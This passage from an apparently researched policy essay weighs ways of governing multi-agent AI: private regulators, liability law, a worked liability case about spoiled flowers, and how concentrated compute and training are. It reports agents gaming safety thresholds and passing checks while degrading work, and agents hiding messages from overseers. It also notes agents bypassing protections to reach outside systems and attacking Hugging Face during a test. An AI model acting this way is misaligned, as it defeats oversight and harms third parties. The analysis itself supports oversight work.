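The regulators might also be too close to the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that much of their expertise would have to come from the AI industry. It suggests making regulators' staff sell their investments in the industry, keeping people who have recently worked in it off their boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience. It notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company such a scheme would cover. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*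 recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurers have strong reason to guard against ordinary losses, but probably less reason to worry about a disaster so large that it would bankrupt them anyway.

California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. Companies that met the private certifiers' standards would have received some protection from liability, according to *Private Governance*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the approach. Participation is voluntary for developers under the final law but mandatory for companies in Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

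### What happened in a simulated market

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests several of these controls in a simulation called SWARM. Most of its agents follow scripts. Some are honest, while others are opportunistic, deceptive or openly hostile. The simulation estimates the probability that each exchange is harmful, rather than labelling it safe or unsafe. "Toxicity" is the average of this probability over the exchanges that agents accept, and "welfare" reflects what the agents gain. Each of the seven scenarios ran five times with different random numbers.

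In the headline result, welfare was 40.2% lower under strict governance than in the ungoverned market (108.50 against 181.38), while toxicity was 0.300 in both. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, because the two scenarios also had different agents and different gains and losses from each exchange. Both had three honest agents, but the ungoverned market had two others and the strict one had four, one of them hostile. Strict rules may therefore have kept toxicity down in a worse population.

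Aiersilan and Savitt also changed one control at a time, which is more informative. Raising the transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from about 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly. Auditing half of all exchanges instead of none made almost no difference to toxicity. Circuit breakers, which froze agents whose toxicity passed a limit, did reduce toxicity when the limit was set well. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, or about 8%, but it also lowered welfare from 147 to 108.5, or about 26%. Tightening it further to 0.20 raised toxicity and lowered welfare again.

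In the simulation, charging agents for the full harm they caused to others lowered welfare from +262 to −67, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. Much of the fall comes from how the simulation counts harm. It subtracts harm to others from welfare only when somebody pays for it, and under the full charge each party to an exchange pays for all of the harm, so the harm is subtracted twice. At half the full charge, the two payments together equal the harm, and welfare is still +97.

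The scripted agents behaved the same way whatever they had to pay, so toxicity didn't change. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt applied the full charge and let the standard for accepting exchanges adjust over time. Toxicity was 34% lower than with a fixed standard, and welfare was 137% higher. This suggests that charges can work if the market responds to what agents do, as Tomašev and colleagues expect.

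Adaptation also helps agents get around the rules. One of the seven scenarios included "threshold dancers", which stay just below the level that would trigger a freeze. That scenario had the highest welfare, at about 355, but toxicity rose to 0.353 and every run failed the simulation's safety and activity criteria. In another companion test, an agent gradually cut its costs by 98% and let the quality of its work decline, but still passed every pass-or-fail check.

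A regulator can't use any of these numbers to set a real limit. Aiersilan and Savitt say they didn't calibrate their estimates of harm against human judgements, and that a limited budget kept their tests with real language models small. The results are better evidence that the details of the rules matter. A legislature that simply ordered agent markets to have taxes, audits and circuit breakers could easily introduce the drawbacks of these measures without making the markets safer.

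### Leaks, overloaded reviewers and capture

Tomašev and colleagues concede several difficulties with their plan, including that a sandbox has to leak to be useful. Customers pay for agents because the agents' work affects the real world, and every channel that lets useful work out could also let out something dangerous. A program an agent writes for a bank, for example, could contain a hidden weakness. The researchers suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. That is sensible, but other companies may meanwhile sell agents that work without any sandbox.

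People may also be unable to check enough of what agents do. Suppose 10,000 agents each make six important requests an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. One reviewer can handle 30 an hour, so the market would need 2,000 reviewers working at all times. The market could review only the largest requests, but an agent might then split a large order into small ones. A highly capable group of agents might also deliberately overload or manipulate the reviewers. AI systems could do some of the checking, but Tomašev and colleagues say that researchers don't yet fully understand how safe it is to have weaker systems oversee much stronger ones.

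Safer agents may lose business too. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent might charge 12 cents for a task that a careless one does for 10. If customers can't tell the two apart, they will choose the cheaper one, and careful agents will gradually disappear from the market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but experience with websites is discouraging. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks. They also cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because bad sites had the most to gain from being certified. A certificate scheme for agents would therefore need someone to check the certifiers.

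The most serious difficulty is that somebody has to run the market. Whoever controls the directory of identities, the deposits and the emergency stop could suspend a competitor's agents or exempt a friend's from the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture this infrastructure and use it as a weapon. They propose limits on how much power and computing any group can gather, but do not settle how to keep the market's governors honest. This risk of capture is a smaller version of the main objection to a single AGI project. Several competing markets would reduce the danger, but somebody would still have to govern the exchanges between them.

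### Whether many agents are easier to govern than one

Despite these problems, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Nobody can reliably read a large model's goals from its internal workings, but an overseer can record, delay or refuse messages and payments between agents. When agents have to pass plans to one another, the overseer has many chances to notice something wrong, while a single system could form the same plan without sending any messages.

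The claim is partly right, but it compares a well-controlled market with an uncontrolled AGI. A developer can also sandbox a single AGI, restrict its tools, and require a person's approval for important actions. And each agent in the market still runs on a model that nobody fully understands, which is why the plan requires every agent to be individually safe.

Exchanges between agents may also contain hidden messages. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed messages to one another in ordinary outputs. Agents in a market could, for example, use the timing of their offers or a pattern in their prices, and an overseer with a complete record of the market might see only normal trading.

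The comparison also depends on whether the agents are in a market whose operator can refuse entry, as in what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. In a well-run market, many agents may well be easier to govern than one AGI, but on the open internet they are probably harder to govern.

A legislature couldn't force every agent into such a market, but it could impose the requirements on businesses it already regulates. It could require banks to refuse payment instructions from any agent without a verified owner, and drug wholesalers to refuse orders from one. This would cover a large part of what agents do with real money and goods, but not the payments they make to one another through blockchains without using a bank. In *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, Osmond (2026) wants financial regulators to adopt governance graphs, and acknowledges significant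 gaps in the oversight of such decentralised finance.

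## The case for holding people liable under existing law

A controlled market for agents protects people only once someone has built it and made firms use it. Supporters of the fifth position think legislators don't yet need to create one, or write any other special rules for AI interactions, because existing law already binds whoever builds or deploys an agent. A firm that carelessly damages someone's property owes compensation for negligence, and a firm that sells a defective product may owe it even if it was careful. Data protection law covers agents that handle personal information, and competition law may even apply too broadly to firms that use pricing software, as a columnist in Mint argued in June 2026. Courts can apply these general standards to new facts case by case, when they know what went wrong.

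Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes. If it could escape liability by using software, it would have a reason to replace the people even if the software was worse.

A Canadian tribunal has already applied this principle. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to honour it and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 without needing a statute on AI. But the case was easy because it involved one company, one chatbot and one customer.

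### Agency law as a guide for engineers

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. If an employee with the right authority signs a contract, the contract binds the employer. But software probably can't be an agent in this sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an apparent consensus that AI agents don't qualify as agents under the common law.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying agency law directly to software. They use it instead as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to limit an agent's authority and protect the outsiders who deal with it. They argue that ordinary software already solves many of these problems. An application programming interface (API) defines the requests one program will accept from another, so an airline's API can refuse a booking without a valid payment, whatever the agent's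 goal. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, which computer scientists have neglected. A human travel agent with this duty, for example, shouldn't choose a worse hotel for a client because it pays a higher commission.

*AI Agents are not ready* raises two objections to relying on agency law. The first is that liability can't deter software, which matters less than it seems because the law only has to deter the companies. The second, more serious objection is that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, so there is no simple pair of principal and agent. This problem gets worse when one company's agent hires another's.

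### Autonomy is no excuse

California has put the principle from the Air Canada case into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an experimental OpenAI agent, Operator, that reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation. If that person sued in California, OpenAI couldn't use the defence that Operator had acted on its own.

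The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that somebody else was partly at fault, according to the summary in AGORA.

A company might argue that nobody could have predicted its agent's behaviour, and this foreseeability defence could bring back some of what AB 316 removed. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the related claim that AI's unpredictability defeats the legal requirements for causation. Negligence usually requires that a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not every detail. A company that lets an agent make payments can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong person, even if it can't predict when or why.

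Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), took the same view of autonomy in a statement on 8 October 2026. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems, including Hugging Face's. *Data protection and privacy risks*, which the ICO published in January, had already said that agents are not, and should not become, legal entities. Companies can't fully control what their agents do, but they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept.

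Data protection law also handles chains of companies better than most law does. Its main duties fall on "controllers", who decide why and how to use personal data. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), some developers have claimed to be controllers only for their own development, maintenance and security work. The ICO wants companies to read the term broadly, and says that setting an agent's permissions or protocols may make a company a controller. If several controllers are responsible for the same damage, Article 82 of the UK's data protection regulation makes each liable to the victim for all of it. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares from them. These rules only help people harmed by the misuse of personal data.

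It is too early to tell how well the ICO can enforce these duties against companies that deploy agents. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, argued on 8 October that existing law already covers most harms from agents. That evening he noted that the ICO had announced enquiries and commitments but no penalties, and that whether the law works well enough is still an open question. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledged on the ICO's behalf in late November that agents raise some new legal questions. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

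### Three companies and a truckload of flowers

Suppose a flower wholesaler in California asks company X's agent to have $90,000 of cut flowers brought from a port. X's agent finds a freight agent built by company Y and tells it to keep the flowers "below 40 degrees". Y's agent passes this on word for word to a truck-booking agent built by company Z. Z designed its agent for European customers, so it reads the figure as Celsius and books an ordinary truck. The truck reaches 30°C, far above the intended limit of about 4°C, and the flowers rot.

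Each output was acceptable by itself. X's agent gave the temperature in Fahrenheit, as is usual in America, Y's repeated the instruction accurately, and Z's chose a truck that stayed below 40 degrees on the scale it assumed. No person chose this combination of companies, because each agent picked the next company while the job was under way.

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that current liability frameworks don't fit chains like this one. She says that AB 316 and the EU's division between providers and deployers both assume that a person authorised a particular AI system and that its developer can be identified. She then tries three older doctrines and finds that each falls short.

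The first comes from product liability. Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a defective product, unless the maker played a substantial role in integrating the part. The assembler is liable instead. Y and Z could say that they supplied sound parts and X assembled them. But X never chose the parts, and may never have heard of Z. A court would have to decide whether a company can assemble a product without knowing what is in it. It could reasonably decide that X assembled this one, since X sold an agent designed to find and use other agents. The wholesaler would also have to establish that the agents are products at all. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, but American courts haven't settled whether it is one.

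An employer's liability for its employees' wrongs, known as *respondeat superior*, looks more promising because X's agent was working for X. Srinivasan thinks the doctrine fails when nobody has authorised the chain of delegation. But employers can be liable even for acts they forbade, so the main obstacle may be that the doctrine requires an employee who did something wrong. X's agent is not an employee, and it isn't clearly at fault. Y and Z also look more like independent contractors, and a business usually isn't liable for its contractors' wrongs.

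The wholesaler might do better to ignore the software and treat company X as the agent it hired. Under American agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. X would then be responsible for Y's conduct, and perhaps for Z's. But the wholesaler would still have to prove that one of the three companies had breached a duty.

The third doctrine is joint liability, which lets a court hold several parties liable for one injury. *Acting with AI* (2026) criticises the habit of blaming either the user or the developer alone, and notes that tort law has long had ways to divide liability. Srinivasan agrees that joint liability could work in theory, but a court has to know what each company contributed, and most multi-agent systems don't record what passes between agents. When the flowers rot, for example, the wholesaler may not know that Z exists.

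Courts have helped victims who faced similar problems of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove whose it was, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that it wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless. If X, Y and Z all behaved acceptably, making them explain what happened won't make any of them liable.

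The wholesaler's lawyer would therefore look for carelessness in the design of the agents. A careful company might not let its agent send or accept a temperature without a unit. A court could decide that reasonable care requires this, and other companies would probably change their agents to avoid being sued. Here general standards work better than detailed rules, because a legislature is unlikely to foresee that an agent will leave out a unit. But the judgement might come years after the loss, and it wouldn't help much if the next chain failed in a different way.

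AB 316 would help the wholesaler only a little. Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defence. The wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so probably all three lose it. The larger gap is that each can still blame the other two, and the statute doesn't divide the loss between them. Its drafters may not have had chains of companies in mind. In Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor gave the example of AI that coaxed children into harming themselves.

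### Logs and identity

Srinivasan proposes three fixes: a log of every handoff between agents, a verifiable identity for each agent, and a default rule for dividing fault. Each log entry would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the flower case, the wholesaler could see from the log that "below 40 degrees" passed from X to Y to Z without a unit, and would know whom to sue.

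The companies that keep the logs may have a reason to alter them after an accident. To make this harder, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If Z later changes "40 degrees" to "40°C", the later codes will no longer match. Z could recalculate all of them, so another company should hold a copy. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO's requests for evidence cover tamper-evident logs and six-part agent identifiers.

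Some of the technology already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, and the US standards institute NIST has made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan thinks a legal duty to use such tools is still needed. But, as an article on AIhub notes, the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and prove causation.

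Logs would expose trade secrets and personal data, so a law would have to limit who can read them. The law would also be difficult to enforce against somebody who anonymously runs an agent on an open-weight model at home. X could refuse to deal with agents that have no verified owner, but its customers would then have fewer agents to choose from. A complete log would show what the agents sent one another, but not which company should have been more careful.

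### Who pays the $90,000

Suppose a court finds all three companies careless and assigns half the fault to X and a quarter each to Y and Z. The wholesaler's compensation would depend on the rule for dividing the loss and on whether every company can pay.

| Rule | What X, Y and Z owe | Wholesaler gets if Z is bankrupt | Wholesaler gets if X is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $30,000 each | $60,000 | $60,000 |
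| Proportional fault | $45,000, $22,500 and $22,500 | $67,500 | $45,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $90,000 each to the wholesaler, then the same shares as above among themselves | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Presumption against X, if X can't rebut it | $90,000 from X | $90,000 | Nothing, unless the law also allows claims against Y and Z |

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they can discourage worthwhile precautions. If X could have prevented the $90,000 loss of flowers by spending $40,000, the precaution would have been worth it. But it would have saved X only $30,000, so X had no financial reason to take it. Proportional fault would have given X a reason, since X's share would be $45,000. But the court would have to put a percentage on each company's carelessness, and the wholesaler would bear the share of any company that can't pay.

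Joint and several liability moves that risk to the companies. If Z is bankrupt, X and Y divide its $22,500 share in proportion to their own fault, so X pays $60,000 in total and Y pays $30,000. This protects the wholesaler well but can be hard on a wealthy company with a small share of the fault.

A presumption against X, the company that began the chain, lets the wholesaler sue a company it already knows. X would have a strong reason to keep logs, since it would need them to prove that Y or Z was at fault. It could also refuse to use agents whose developers won't agree to reimburse it. But Z has less reason to be careful if the wholesaler usually recovers everything from X, and X may deal only with large companies that can afford to reimburse it.

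California already has a default rule for much of this. Since 1986, defendants there have generally been jointly and severally liable for a victim's economic losses, and liable only for their own share of harms such as pain and suffering. The rotten flowers are an economic loss, so the wholesaler could collect the full $90,000 from any company it proved to be at fault. A new rule for dividing fault would therefore add less in California than a duty to keep logs, because without logs the wholesaler may be unable to prove that any company was at fault.

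### Treating the agents as a company

If a court can't find fault in any of the companies, it might look for fault in the group of agents itself. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) is an interview about this with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency. The interviewer, Matija Franklin, also worked on the plan for a controlled agent market.

List says a group counts as an agent if it has a representation of its environment, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue them. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, but a crowd walking through a square can't. When a company causes harm and no individual is to blame, there is a "responsibility gap", which the law can fill by making the company itself pay. List suggests corporate liability as a template for AI, though he doesn't think all of it would carry over.

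The agents that shipped the flowers probably don't qualify, because they came together for one job and had no common representation of the temperature they were supposed to maintain. A permanent group with shared memory and stable goals would be a better candidate. High ability wouldn't be enough on its own. List describes a study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller created an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each question on multiple-choice exams. This student did much better on average than the real ones, but a set of popular answers has no goals and can't be responsible for anything.

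List also asks how anyone could punish an AI collective. A court can strip a corporation of its assets, but a group of agents usually runs on other people's servers and spends other people's money. The group might still hold cryptocurrency, prepaid computing credits, or deposits of the kind that Tomašev and colleagues propose. A court could order a market operator to hand over a deposit, but it couldn't easily seize cryptocurrency if only the agents had the key. Shutting the agents down would prevent further harm but wouldn't compensate anyone.

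Legal personhood could therefore leave victims worse off. If the group of agents were the only defendant and owned $5,000, the wholesaler would lose at least $85,000 while X, Y and Z kept their money. Desai and Riedl warn that personhood for software could create such liability shields. A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring each AI collective to hold enough assets or insurance, and by keeping the companies behind it liable for any remaining losses.

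A bill from Argentina's government would create "automated companies" that AI agents can run without employees. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, the company would have the rights, debts and assets, not the program. Creditors could therefore seize whatever the company owned. The Presidencia de la Nación, President Milei's office, defended the plan in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), arguing that AI-run companies will need a legal framework.

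The bill has since become less radical. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) noted in July that a company could have no shareholders but would still need a person to answer for its debts. In August the governing party reopened the stalled committee debate (Ybarra, 2026, in *Senado*), and its Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced changes to define human responsibility more clearly. The bill was still before the Senate in early October. Novedades del Sur's *El Gobierno avanzó en el Congreso mientras persisten las dificultades económicas* doesn't list it among the measures that advanced in late November, so it probably hasn't passed. Some American states, by contrast, are drafting laws to prohibit AI personhood, as Undark (2026) reported in March.

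### Large losses, insurance and harm that hasn't happened yet

Even a clear rule on fault can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected harm is $20 million a year, so a $5 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth taking. But the company can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected cost is $500,000, and it will save money by skipping the precaution. If the loss occurs, the victims will recover at most 2.5% of it.

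Compulsory insurance would correct part of this. If the company had to insure against the full $2 billion, its premium would be at least about $20 million, and it would have a good reason to take the precaution if the insurer lowered the premium in return. But insurers limit how much they cover, and they have little experience estimating the chance of a rare disaster. A government could pay losses above a set limit, though taxpayers would then bear some of the risk.

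For ordinary losses, the victim's own insurance may be more useful. If the wholesaler had insured its flowers against spoiling in transit, the insurer could pay the $90,000 without first deciding whether X, Y or Z was at fault. It could then try to recover the money from the three companies. The insurer would still need the logs, but it would have more money and legal experience than the wholesaler. It might also notice that the same mistake had ruined other shipments.

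Compensation also comes too late for people who have been killed. The prospect of paying it can make companies more careful, but only if they expect the harm and think a court will hold them liable. Neither is likely for the hospitals whose agents all ordered extra supplies of a scarce drug, because each order was sensible for its own hospital. Courts can sometimes forbid a harmful act in advance, but somebody has to foresee it and know whom to sue. The agents in the flower case could have found one another and booked the truck within minutes, leaving little time for either.

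Regulators can act earlier. The ICO requires organisations to assess the risks before they deploy an agent that is likely to endanger people's information, and Malcolm says the ICO will act against companies that rush to market without building in privacy controls. In the hospital case, a regulator would also need the power to see many hospitals' orders and limit them before the drug ran out. That power goes well beyond holding each hospital liable for its own conduct.

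## How concentrated advanced AI is, and what the law can reach

Supporters of the five positions disagree partly about facts. Merging or supervising the leading developers would cover most advanced AI only if a few developers continue to control it. Goertzel and Buterin expect it to spread too widely for governments to track, and the plan for agent markets assumes many agents with different owners. Supporters also disagree about whether a regulator could find and stop dispersed AI.

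### Few makers, many holders

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no model since had led for four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

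The short leads are good evidence that no developer was pulling away from the others, at least with models outsiders could test, though a company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. They also make it hard for one company to slow down alone. At this pace, if the leader paused for six months, the lead would change hands three or four times before it resumed.

The competition is nevertheless among a few companies. In Epoch AI's table from late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. Epoch calculated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at about three months, so the gap isn't clearly closing.

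Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

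For some attacks, that time has already passed. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Publishing a model's weights lets many people have copies, but a few companies still do the training. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba made many of the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese government could order these companies to stop publishing new models, whereas an American regulator could at most restrict the models' use in the US.

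Computing power is concentrated more by owner than by location. At the end of 2025 the largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That was less than 2% of the world's total of about 15.7 million. But one company can own many sites and link them to train a single model. It might do this because supplying five gigawatts of electricity in one place is hard, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

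A run like that would still be centralised in the sense that matters to a regulator, because one company could stop it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such runs from community training, in which many owners pool their chips over the internet.

Large numbers of agents don't imply many owners either. METR found that about 1,200 agents, all belonging to OpenAI, were involved in the July 2026 evaluation during which many of them attacked Hugging Face.

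In mid-2026, firms rarely connected agents on purpose, and most of the exceptions Reid and colleagues found were inside a single organisation. Coding tools start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel, and employees' assistants encounter one another in shared documents. In customer service, one agent may pass a query to a specialist agent, but often only one is active at a time. Many firms also buy their agents from suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which adds to the concentration.

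This finding comes from conversations with selected firms, so it can't establish how common connected agents are worldwide, and it provides little evidence about consumers' agents. Still, it suggests that a patchwork AGI made of separately owned agents was mostly a forecast in mid-2026.

### Training a model over the internet

Decentralists argue that even the making of advanced AI will disperse. This depends on whether computers in many places can train a model together.

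During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. To share the work, each chip processes different text and calculates its own adjustments. The chips then average these adjustments so they all start the next step with the same weights. In a data centre they do this several times a second, over connections that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of the internet connections between contributors at hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times slower.

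Home upload speeds are often lower still. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model with 671 billion parameters at 60 megabits per second if participants exchanged every adjustment in full. Each parameter's adjustment takes 32 bits and has to be both sent and received, so a single update would take 2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about eight days. Training would need about 235,000 updates, which would take some 5,000 years.

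Developers have found ways to train models with far less communication between computers. *Covenant-72B*, a March 2026 report by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers and paid contributors could help train without anyone's prior approval. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed to less than a hundredth of their full size, so their chips were training about 94.5% of the time.

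Pluralis, the company behind *Agora*, instead split the 8.6 billion parameters of its Pluralis-8B model into seven stages. Each contributor's machine held only one stage, so people with ordinary graphics chips could take part. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines helped train the model, at 63% of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

Dispersal also makes training less effective. Epoch cites research in which dividing a training run among eight groups of chips reduced performance as much as cutting its computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups, Epoch estimates that a run would need six times as much computation to match one in a data centre. This is a long extrapolation, but developers with enough chips could probably supply the extra computation.

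Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts, is easier to spread across many machines because each can produce attempts separately. The INTELLECT-2 project improved an existing open-weight model this way with the help of more than 800 machines. Others can therefore keep improving a model after its developer releases it.

### How far the internet runs are behind

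Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual formula of six times the parameters times the training tokens (6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹²). The table compares this with Pluralis-8B and with two models that companies trained in their own or rented data centres. The figures for the last two are Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Who supplied the chips | Computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold (10²⁵) |
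|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 330 contributor machines and a few run by the company | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.003 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | About 17 participants at a time, usually with eight chips each | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | One company | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 50 |

Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much computation to train as Grok 4, which was more than a year old by late 2026. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. This is impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but far from the frontier.

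0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run of this kind, saying in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. The number of parameters alone doesn't show which run was larger, because a larger model may take less computation to train if it learns from less text.

Epoch estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. However, the two 2026 runs don't suggest another twentyfold rise, because both are smaller than 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the top of Epoch's range for the largest internet runs up to the end of 2025.

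Epoch expects the main limit to be the number of chips a network can gather. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, and at its peak it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That would exceed the EU threshold but not the one in the American state laws. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch thinks that internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade, and that frontier companies have little reason to join them because their own data centres are more efficient.

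The table also suggests that publishing models matters more for now than training them over the internet. Kimi K2.5, which one company trained and then gave away, took about 12 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for Grok 4. If Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is right, Kimi K2.5 took less than an eightieth as much computation as Grok 4. Recent open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator that monitored only larger training runs would have missed all of them.

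### What a regulator would have to find

A training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days, fewer than the size of frontier data centres might suggest. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, about what an H100 achieves in practice, so the run takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost around $90 million. In one building, they would use about four megawatts including cooling, which is not unusual for a non-AI data centre.

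A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145,000 of the same chips for 100 days and use around 200 megawatts. Satellite images, electricity contracts and building permits would reveal a site that large, so they work well for finding frontier training. They would be much less useful for finding runs near the EU threshold, even if nobody tried to hide those runs.

At eight chips per site, the usual minimum for Covenant-72B, 2,900 chips would occupy about 360 sites. Each site would use roughly as much electricity as ten American homes, so an inspector looking for unusual buildings or power bills would find nothing. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which would require owners to move clusters larger than 16 H100s to supervised sites, would not apply to sites this small.

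But dispersing a training run would give the regulator more people to find. On Epoch's extrapolation, a run at 360 sites would need about three times as much computation to produce an equally good model, so the organisers would have to recruit around 1,100 sites or keep the original 360 running for 300 days. Any site's owner might talk, quit or keep records. A regulator could also watch for large data transfers between sites, although compression makes these smaller and monitoring them would raise serious privacy objections.

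The projects so far have been easy to find because they recruit in public. Pluralis had a public dashboard, and Covenant-72B's participants registered on a blockchain that anyone can read. A secret run would be harder to find, but its organisers couldn't advertise for contributors, so they would have more difficulty gathering thousands of chips.

These projects would also have been easier to stop than the word "decentralised" suggests. In Pluralis's run, a single program called the Authorizer controlled which machines could join. Avraham and colleagues count 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, so the run would probably have dwindled if a court had ordered Pluralis to stop admitting machines. Lidin and colleagues relied on Cloudflare, a large internet company, to store the updates that participants exchanged, and a program called a validator selected which participants' updates to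 use in each round.

Later projects could avoid some of these weak points. Pluralis's code is public, and participants who trust one another can use it to train a model without the Authorizer. A regulator could have stopped either run while it was going on, but couldn't be sure of stopping every later one.

### Software that nobody owns in court

Courts have already faced defendants without an obvious owner, mostly in cases about cryptocurrency. Developers can put a program on a blockchain so that nobody can later change it or switch it off.

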